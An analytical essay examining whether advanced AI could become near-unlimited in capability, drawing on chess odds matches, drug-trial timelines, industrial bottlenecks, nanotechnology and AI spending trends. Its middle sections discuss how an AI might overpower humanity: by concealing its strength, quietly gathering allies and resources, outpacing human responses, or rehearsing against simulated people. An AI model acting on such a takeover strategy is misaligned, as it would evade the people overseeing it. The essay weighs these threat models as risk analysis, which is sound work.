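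The timing is stronger evidence. Our species is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, after 96 per cent of its history had passed. The writer David Chapman, whom a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes, is right that the huge increase in human power since the Industrial Revolution can't have come from better brains. But he exaggerates when he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, since hunter-gatherers had fire and had settled most of the world's land before anyone farmed.

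Culture still depends on intelligence. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* cites findings that culture starts to accumulate only once individuals are good enough at solving problems. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) describes an experiment with virtual artefacts in which reasoning played an important part in innovation, but groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. Neither brains nor culture alone would have been enough for the Moon landing, so it makes little sense to ask what share of it we owe to each.

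### AI can have a culture too

If human power comes from shared knowledge, AI has advantages. A language model learns from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it starts with much of human culture. Its copies can also pass what they learn directly to one another, far faster than people can teach each other.

A simple model shows how much better sharing could matter. Suppose that each generation makes one unit of discoveries and passes on a share *r* of everything it knows. The total then settles at

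1 / (1 − *r*)

If the generation passes on nothing, the total is 1. The total rises to 2 if it passes on half, 10 if it passes on 90 per cent, and 100 if it passes on 99 per cent. In this model, the last improvements in sharing add far more to the total than the first.

Other assumptions give the opposite result. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that going from no sharing to a little brings most of the benefit, in which case humans already have most of it and AI has little left to gain from sharing more. He replies that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, although it came long after both. Sharing everything with everyone may not be ideal. Derex and Boyd found that innovation was greatest in large populations that were only partly connected, presumably because separate groups try different things. An AI's developers could also partly connect its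 copies.

So even if the cultural account is right, a more capable AI could still endanger humanity. The danger would more likely come from a large population of AIs that could build on one another's work for years than from a single brilliant AI working alone.

### What one step can show

Even if we knew exactly why humans overtook chimpanzees, one example couldn't show that every later increase in intelligence would bring as large an advantage. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that the step from chimpanzees to humans can't be repeated. Humans went from having no science to having physics that predicts the motion of the planets, and from no accumulated technology to a great deal of it. A later mind could only improve on what already exists. He adds that we can already say a lot about a future superintelligence, such as how the speed of light would limit it, while chimpanzees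 understand almost nothing about human politics.

Vinding's argument is more convincing about understanding than about power. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery lost about 50 men and killed more than 10,000 Sudanese. Both sides had human brains, and both had long had language and technology. A difference of degree in technology was enough to decide the battle, so an AI wouldn't need an advantage as fundamental as the one humans have over apes to win a conflict.

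### How much room is there above the best humans?

Games let us measure what extra skill is worth. Headroom is the room for improvement above the best humans. Noughts and crosses has none, since careful adults already play it perfectly. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that headroom can be small when a task is too hard for anyone, as with detailed weather forecasts a month ahead.

Professionals had studied Go for centuries without knowing how much better it could be played. Nielsen recounts that after the program AlphaGo Master beat the world's best players, one of them, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board to make the game fair. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a LessWrong discussion, says that in their experience the program KataGo can give the best humans three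 or four stones and have an even game.

Chess seems to leave less room for improvement beyond the best humans. Vinding cites an estimate that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600, compared with Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. By the rating formula, Carlsen would score about 1.6 per cent against a perfect player. That gap of 718 points is far smaller than the gap of roughly 2,500 between a beginner and Carlsen. But ratings from ordinary games probably understate the value of extra skill, because games between near-perfect players usually end in a draw, however much a program improves beyond that level. A better test would start the program with fewer pieces.

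### Playing without a rook

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested whether the smarter side always wins by playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with some of its pieces removed. He put his own rating at about 1100, which gave him at best a one-in-a-million chance of winning a normal game. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen. Stockfish won about half the games when it started without its two bishops, and nearly all when it started without a rook. He concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome.

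That conclusion is right, but Stockfish was the wrong program for measuring the limit. It chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so it doesn't try to set traps that only a weak player would fall into. Since then, volunteers have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, against networks that imitate human players. According to Lichess, the website where Leela plays, Leela will accept a worse position to avoid exchanging pieces, because exchanges help the side that is ahead.

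Leela has done far better than an earlier chess program, Komodo Dragon, at knight odds (starting without a knight). Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches with grandmasters, according to Marcogio9 (2024) in *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*. Leela later beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, by 14 to 2 at the same odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the program still won by 9.5 to 4.5 when it gave him a rook instead.

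Those were blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, with prize money and precautions against cheating. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. Leela started 31 of the games without one of its rooks, against players with an average rating of 2166, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won scored at least 97 per cent on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some who scored over 90 per cent still lost.

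The table gives the human rating at which a match should be about even. A typical international master is rated about 2400, and grandmasters generally need 2500.

| Leela gives up | Human's thinking time | Rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2400 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2000 |
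| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2900 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | about 2600 |
| Queen | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 2300 to 2400 |

These figures are rough. The two-knight figure is a guess based on very few games. The queen figure dates from March 2025, and the program has changed since then. Casual online results may also overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people tend to stop playing, or choose a harder setting, once they start to win.

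The project estimates that giving the humans more time to think, with a long game instead of blitz, lowers Leela's performance at rook odds by about 600 points. In a 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen for a knight, and several grandmasters failed to win a majority of their points. Practice also helps. Jeffery Xiong had a losing score on his first day of the challenge but finished ahead by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

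Leela's skill stops being enough when it has too few pieces left to create complications. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat it within nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter used titotal's method of avoiding mistakes and exchanging pieces. By the usual count, a player with all the pieces has 39 points of material, against 30 for one without a queen. If they exchange all their bishops and knights, the score becomes 27 to 18, so the lead grows from 30 to 50 per cent. Each exchange also leaves fewer ways to go wrong, which makes chess a little more like noughts and crosses, a game too simple for extra skill to help.

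Skill can therefore make up for a large disadvantage, larger than people thought a few years ago, but not for every disadvantage. Leela couldn't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

### Do clever people rule the world?

Among humans, intelligence is not enough for power. Many of John von Neumann's colleagues thought he was the cleverest person they had ever met. He advised the American government on nuclear weapons and reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal. Presidents with no comparable reputation for intelligence decided against it. People gain power through ambition, allies, money and luck as well as intelligence, and leaders can ignore even the cleverest adviser.

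This is weak evidence about AI, because humans differ so little from one another. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann's brain does not seem to have been even twice the average size. No human has ever made a million copies of himself or done a year's thinking in an afternoon, so history can't show how much power such a person would get.

Vinding disputes that the range of human ability is narrow. Computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a chess novice to beating the world champion. That is a good reason not to assume an AI will go quickly from average to genius in any field. But much of the gap between novice and champion comes from learning rather than from differences between brains, because a champion has practised for years and a novice hasn't.

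Exceptional people sometimes achieve things that others would have called impossible. Expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* gives the examples of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison, and Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender. These cases are good evidence that locking up an AI, or letting it only talk, doesn't make it harmless. But the two men's skill made other people's force more effective rather than replacing it. Guzmán had a rich criminal organisation outside the prison, and Voss had the police outside the bank.

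### Where the world differs from a game

Chess has fixed rules, but people can change the rules of a society when they start to lose. During the Second World War, Germany forged British banknotes in huge numbers. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* sees this as a sign that a clever enemy could easily bring down an economy. Another replies that governments can issue new money and reverse suspicious gains. In 1943 the Bank of England stopped issuing notes of £10 and above. An AI could also look for moves nobody had thought to forbid, so flexible rules don't always favour humans.

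Unlike chess players, who can see the whole board, each side in a real conflict can hide its strength, and one side may not know that there is a conflict at all. titotal thinks that secrets, betrayal and new technology all favour the more intelligent side. Several commenters point out that an AI short of resources would be foolish to fight openly when it could make allies or gather resources quietly. But secrecy also works against the AI, which might not know who was watching it or which allies would betray it.

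Players also take turns, so a computer can't use most of its speed. Outside a game, a fast AI could act many times before people responded once. This could matter a lot, given that humans gain 600 points from a slow game.

Most real contests don't simply have one winner and one loser. Suppose two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash, however clever they are. A government that firmly committed to shutting down its data centres after any attack might deter a much more intelligent AI in the same way, provided the AI believed the commitment and couldn't prevent the shutdown.

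Finally, Leela can practise in games that it can lose without harm. Its handicapped versions had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025. An AI planning to overpower humanity could rehearse against simulated people, but if the simulation didn't accurately predict how governments would react, the AI might not find out until its first real attempt.

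## What cannot be achieved by thinking alone?

As with conflict, an AI can't fully rehearse medicine or engineering. Somebody has to give a new drug to patients before anyone knows whether it works, and somebody has to build a new machine before it can do anything. Both take time and materials as well as thought. The claim of near-unlimited capability therefore depends on how much of the work of curing ageing or rebuilding matter is thinking, and on how far an AI could shorten the rest.

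### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force gains a lot from another pilot if it has spare planes, but almost nothing if it doesn't. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world within days and the idea that they would add very little.

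A simple formula shows why people can disagree so widely. Let I be the supply of intelligence and P the supply of everything physical, such as laboratories and machines, with both equal to 1 today. If neither can easily replace the other, output might be

Y = 2 / (1/I + 1/P)

Suppose scientific output Y depends on intelligence I and physical inputs P according to the formula Y = 2IP/(I + P), with I and P equal at first. If P stays fixed, ten times as much intelligence raises output by 82 per cent, and infinite intelligence only doubles it. If intelligence can replace physical inputs more easily, the formula might instead be Y = √(I·P). A millionfold increase in intelligence then raises output a thousandfold, and there is no ceiling. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth for science as a whole, and the answer surely differs between mathematics and medicine.

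Amodei lists five things that hold intelligence back. He thinks AI could find ways around most of them.

| Limiting factor | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on earlier ones | Test-tube methods that replace animal experiments |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their theories | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
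| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors soon ruin predictions of a chaotic system | Better tools for measuring and controlling the system |
| Human constraints | Laws require clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits | Better-designed trials and less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

He expects these factors to limit AI severely at first and less over time, although physical laws will always limit it. In biology, he guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

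His main argument is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

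A cleverer biologist could probably have shortened the 25-year delay in the CRISPR example, but part of the delay was due to missing data. In 2005, researchers compared CRISPR DNA sequences with a large collection of virus and bacterial genomes and worked out that parts of the sequences came from viruses. Nobody had that collection in the 1980s.

A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei does expect AI to improve itself, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve. Amodei is right if the first formula is roughly correct, but if the second is, the commenter has found a serious gap in his forecast.

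### Ten years minus two

Suppose researchers take two years to design a drug and eight years to test it. An AI that thought infinitely fast would cut the total from ten years to eight. Any larger gain would have to come from shortening the testing.

Something like this happened in 2020. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, 11 months later. Infinitely fast design would have saved two days. (Decades of earlier research had made such quick design possible.)

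AI could shorten testing too. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), suggests that simulation could soon replace some steps, such as testing for poisonous effects in several species of animal. Stronger drugs would also need smaller trials. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect, a standard trial needs about

n = 16/d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. A drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, but one that is four times as effective needs only 25.

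The table adds these gains together. The savings in the third and fourth rows are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Years of thinking | Years of testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 0 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| Simulation also replaces two years of tests | 0 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| Stronger drugs also save three years | 0 | 3 | 3.3 times |
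| All testing takes one year | 0 | 1 | 10 times |

All of this assumes that the drug works, but only about one in ten of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds. A company that tested such drugs one at a time, for eight years each, would wait 80 years on average for a success. If it tested 22 at once, it would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success within eight years. If AI raised each drug's chance of success to 50 per cent, four drugs would be enough. (This assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will all fail.)

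Running trials in parallel allows many drugs to arrive together, although it doesn't make any single drug arrive sooner. A century of progress might fit into a decade this way, even if every drug still took several years.

The last row of the table comes from a remark by Amodei, who speculated in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo replied in Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats whose ovaries have been removed, and the results predict the effect on humans unusually well. Almost 84 per cent of the final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58 per cent for all diseases. But those trials still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years,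 because researchers have to wait until enough of them break a bone. They cost $500 million to $1 billion each, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

Teslo also points out that AI needs data from human trials to learn which drugs will work in humans. Better predictions could make trials more successful, but somebody has to run many trials first. She recommends more small, early trials, which are quick and teach researchers a lot about a disease.

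Ageing is an extreme case, because the full effect of a drug that slows it would take decades to appear. Amodei acknowledges that AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without anyone yet knowing. A trial could still give early evidence. About 5 per cent of 80-year-olds die within a year. If a drug halved that rate, a one-year trial with about 900 people in each group would probably detect the difference, but it wouldn't show whether a 30-year-old who took the drug would live to 150.

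### A century in a decade?

Amodei's public forecasts varied during 2026. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would find drugs so fast that the approval process would "get jammed up". He also suggested that smarter AI might add less value once AI had solved human biology, since harder mathematics might not matter much after that. On 30 June he was more cautious. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي»*, he did not expect AI to deliver a century of progress in biology within the next two years, but said it might do so in a decade.

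*Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reports that at the same event Amodei largely agreed with the chemist Derek Lowe that biology is far more complex than computer chips. Lowe argues that engineers can improve a chip quickly because people designed it, but nobody designed the body, so researchers first have to find out how it works. Amodei called biology a "super messy evolved system" but hoped that AI could make sense of it. In July he said that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

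On 10 November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*). His 2024 essay had been more careful, allowing that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

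*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that former German health minister Karl Lauterbach and other doctors called the timeline impossible. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such predictions "complete BS". His company had evaluated about 50 AI firms on 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own, according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*. This is good evidence about the tools Vertex tried, but weak evidence about much more capable AI. Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, made an objection that applies to any AI: "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent" (Kalinic, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*).

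The dates support Ricks. If testing still takes eight years, a cure that regulators approve by November 2036 must enter trials by November 2028. For Amodei's prediction to come true, either cures for all these diseases must enter trials within two years or testing must become much faster. Faster testing is possible, but it depends on regulators, patients and the diseases as well as on AI.

### Physics on paper and enzymes in bacteria

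AI's most impressive results in 2026 were on problems that could be solved by thinking alone. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The model also found errors in some of the human solutions.

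These were well-defined calculations, so the answers followed from the theory and the numbers in the question, without an experiment. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* likewise notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where people can check results quickly, such as mathematics.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years for one person working full time. But a DNA sequence doesn't show everything an enzyme does in a living cell, and as of early October nobody knew what this system was for.

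The discovery may not have been entirely Claude's either. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. In any case, the agents were searching DNA that people had already collected and sequenced.

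AI can speed up some laboratory work. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. The model finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4 per cent; the laboratory's figure was 96.33. The laboratory still had to prepare the sample and run the instruments. Robots could take over that work, but chemical reactions and cell growth would still take time.

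### The factory behind the bomb

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) concludes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that some 80 per cent of the project's money went on the plants that made the bombs' nuclear fuel. The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, where most of the uranium plants stood, took 63 per cent, and the plutonium works at Hanford took 21 per cent. Los Alamos, whose physicists are the focus of popular accounts of the bomb, accounted for $74 million, or 4 per cent, and other research and development for another 4 per cent.

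A superintelligence that did all the work of Los Alamos for free would have cut the cost of the Manhattan Project by only 4 per cent. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein makes a similar point about Germany, whose physicists understood a good deal but never came close to industrial production.

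But better thinking could have saved much more than 4 per cent. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so the Americans built plants for three. One plant, Y-12, used giant magnets and cost $478 million, a quarter of the whole budget. Its operators had shut most of it down by the end of 1946 because a rival method was cheaper. A superintelligence might have chosen the best method from the start or invented a better one, but it would still have needed a very large factory.

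The first atomic bombs cost much more than later ones because the factories had to be built first. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average for the first few devices at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, many times what it cost to make one more. An AI's inventions might also be slow and expensive to make the first time, then quick to produce.

### Factories that build factories

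AI could remove much of the industrial bottleneck if robots built the factories. Even before then, it could make human workers more productive by directing them. If AI doubled each worker's output, then tripled that by running firms better, and doubled the number of manual workers, physical production would rise about twelvefold. Such a gain could happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

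The number of robots could grow for much longer if robots build more robots. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into new buildings and equipment, and robots did all the work, the stock would double in about two years. Good management by AI might shorten this to one year. The estimate is very rough, because a factory that makes shoes can't simply switch to making robots.

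Suppose that the world starts with 100,000 humanoid robots. If 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there would be enough energy for 100 trillion. Getting there would take 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. But manufacturers usually find cheaper and faster methods as they make more of something. If the time per doubling halved after every three doublings, the total could never exceed

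3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

The halving can't continue forever, because it would eventually require robots to build copies of themselves in less than a second. Small bodies with brains can reproduce fast. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. But flies find their food ready-made, while robots also have to build chip factories. If the number of robots doubles every year and the supply of chips doubles every three years, chips will soon run short.

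Amodei expects much slower growth. He told Patel that AI might make the economy grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, and that it would take perhaps another year or two to revolutionise robotics. A decade of growth at those rates would make the economy 2.6 to 6.2 times as large, while doubling every year would make it about 1,000 times as large. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites an even faster estimate for one industry. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

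All of these rates are far above the world economy's recent growth of roughly 3 per cent a year. The fastest would make the dominance claim more plausible, because an AI with its own factories would no longer depend on human workers. But the rates measure only how quickly robots could make more of what people already know how to build.

### Could machines build anything atom by atom?

Molecular nanotechnology is a good test of the claim that advanced AI would have near-unlimited capability, because it would come close to general power over matter. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines called assemblers, which could build objects, including copies of themselves, by bringing reactive molecules together at precise points. His more technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a one-kilogram factory that could make its own weight in products, largely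 of diamond-like carbon, in about an hour.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He began by showing why assemblers would have to copy themselves. One assembler placing a billion atoms per second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. But if an assembler contained a billion atoms, it could copy itself in a second. After a minute there would be 2⁶⁰ assemblers, or about a billion billion, and together they could make the 30 grams in less than a thousandth of a second.

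Smalley then gave two reasons why assemblers could not work:

- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction depends on perhaps a dozen nearby atoms as well as the two that bond. An assembler would need an arm to control each of them, and there isn't room for so many arms in a space about a nanometre wide.
- **Sticky fingers.** The atom that an arm was carrying would often stick to the arm and refuse to let go.

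Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that pick up individual atoms. An assembler would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the right spot, and ordinary chemical bonds would keep the neighbouring atoms in place. Ribosomes in living cells build proteins without such fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, which would rule out products such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without water. Smalley insisted that pushing two molecules together is not enough to make them react as intended.

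Drexler had the stronger argument about whether mechanical "fingers" could place single atoms. In 2003 a team in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a crystal and put another in its place, by mechanical force alone. But the team had shown only one reaction on one surface, which is very far from building a machine that can make almost anything. A panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would be, or what range of products they could make.

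Living cells prove that some molecular factories are possible. A bacterial ribosome joins up to about 20 amino acids per second in an order set by genetic instructions, and some bacteria can copy themselves in 20 minutes. At that rate, the descendants of a single bacterium would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but they run out of food long before then, just as assemblers would run out of energy or raw materials. Living things make wood, bone and shell, but not steel or jet engines, so biology doesn't prove that Drexler's dry, diamond-building factories would work.

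Researchers have since learned to fold DNA into chosen shapes, design new proteins with AI and place single atoms in electronic devices, but nobody has built a general assembler. In 2013 chemists in Manchester built an artificial molecule that joins amino acids in a set order, though it takes hours to make each bond.

AI could help a great deal with nanotechnology. Chemical reactions are fast, and a laboratory can run thousands of small experiments at once, so the field might progress much faster than research on ageing. But even a perfect molecular assembler could only rearrange atoms into stable structures. It couldn't turn lead into gold, and it couldn't cure ageing until somebody found out which molecules in the body to change.

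Some forecasters expect AI to overcome the obstacles quickly. Epoch AI quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who predicts that within a year or two, a population of superhuman AIs will probably invent technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve very rapidly once it automated AI research, but points out that hardly anyone has estimated how hard these technologies are to build.

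Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. Such estimates can be right. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, though Epoch AI admits that it picked a successful example. Forecasters don't have to predict how a superintelligence would think. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build an assembler within a few years, smarter ones could too. If the experts couldn't, the estimate would at least identify the steps where greater intelligence would have to help. In July 2026 Epoch AI knew of only one public estimate of this kind, Binder's estimate for solar power.

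## Is such an AI inevitable?

Even if a godlike AI is possible, somebody still has to build it. People who call it inevitable may mean that logic or physics requires it, that it will arrive if present trends continue, or that it will arrive because nobody can stop it.

Logic and the laws of physics alone don't make godlike AI inevitable. They are consistent with a world where governments close every chip factory next year, or where an asteroid destroys the factories. Someone who thinks that every event follows necessarily from earlier ones could call godlike AI inevitable if it arrives, but would also have to call its absence inevitable if it doesn't.

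### If it is possible, will it come eventually?

The best argument that godlike AI is inevitable if it is possible comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His technological completion conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

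He reasons that as tools and knowledge improve, a neglected technology gets easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. The first human genome, for example, took 13 years and nearly $3 billion to sequence. A laboratory can now sequence one in days for less than $1,000.

Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while other research continues. The conjecture also depends on research continuing, and a catastrophe could end research before it is complete.

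The conjecture is plausible, but it gives little support to the claim that AI will soon be able to do almost anything. It has no date, so it would still be true if a cure for ageing took 10,000 years. It also covers only possible technologies, and people disagree about whether a general molecular assembler is possible. For the same reason, it gives no support to the transcendence claim.

Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb with a yield of about 50 million tons of TNT, and no country keeps one that large today.

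### How long can spending keep growing?

The argument from trends includes dates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year because of three factors. Spending, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year, is the easiest of these to test because it can't exceed the world's total output.

If spending is S, world output is W and spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the two become equal after

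n = ln(W/S) / ln 2.5

years. The research firm Gartner expects the world to spend $2.75 trillion on AI in 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* puts world output at $123.6 trillion, using figures from the International Monetary Fund. The ratio is about 45, so n is 4.2 years.

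Gartner's total includes software and services, while the 2.5-fold trend is for computing hardware, so the table also gives narrower measures. The table keeps world output fixed at its 2026 level.

| Type of spending | 2026 | Expected growth in 2027 | Years to reach world output at 2.5-fold growth | Years at the expected 2027 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | $2.75 trillion | 47.5% | 4.2 | 9.8 |
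| AI infrastructure | $1.56 trillion | 53% | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| AI servers | $0.53 trillion | 81% | 6.0 | 9.2 |

Ordinary economic growth hardly changes the result. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports a forecast of 3.1 per cent for 2026. Growth at that rate would move the limit from 4.2 years away to 4.3. If AI made the world economy double every year, the limit would be about 17 years away, but that assumes an enormous economic transformation has already begun.

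Spending would have to slow long before it equalled world output, because people also need food and housing. Three more years of 2.5-fold growth would bring total AI spending to 35 per cent of today's world output, close to the share of its own output that the United States spent on its military at the height of the Second World War.

The slowdown seems to have started. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. That is still very fast growth, but it is 1.84-fold rather than 2.5-fold. Gartner also attributes part of the growth in server spending to rising prices, especially for memory, and that part buys no extra compute.

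Companies are also running short of cash to invest. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon had $36.4 billion left over after their running costs and investments. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. They can borrow the difference for a while, but lenders will expect AI to earn the money back. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

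Electricity sets another limit. Suppose AI chips used 0.2 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, the middle of the range Forethought cites. If their consumption grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it in less than seven years. More efficient chips would delay this. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they reached limits on power and other inputs, probably well within a decade.

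### What happens when spending levels off?

AI wouldn't stop improving if yearly spending stopped growing. A dollar would still buy about 1.5 times as much compute each year, and algorithms would still become about three times as efficient. If those two trends lasted, effective compute would grow by

1.5 × 3 = 4.5

times a year. An order of magnitude would then take about 18 months instead of a year, and a decade would bring growth of about 3.4 million-fold instead of ten billion-fold.

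Algorithms might improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If algorithmic efficiency rose only 1.5-fold a year, the decade's growth would be about 3,300-fold. But AI might speed up research enough to make up for the missing money.

Existing abilities would also become much cheaper and spread through the economy, even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues call this "Cognitive Industrialization". They warn that the savings could be smaller than they look, since attackers and defenders in cybersecurity might both respond to lower prices by using far more AI.

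Present trends therefore make much more capable AI likely, but the fastest one can't continue at its past rate for another decade. Nobody can extrapolate these trends to an AI that can do almost anything.

### Are five likely steps likely together?

An argument can fail even if every step in it is likely. The near-unlimited claim needs five: growing compute, new kinds of ability, self-improvement, power over the world and no ceiling in the way. If each has a 90 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is

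0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent.

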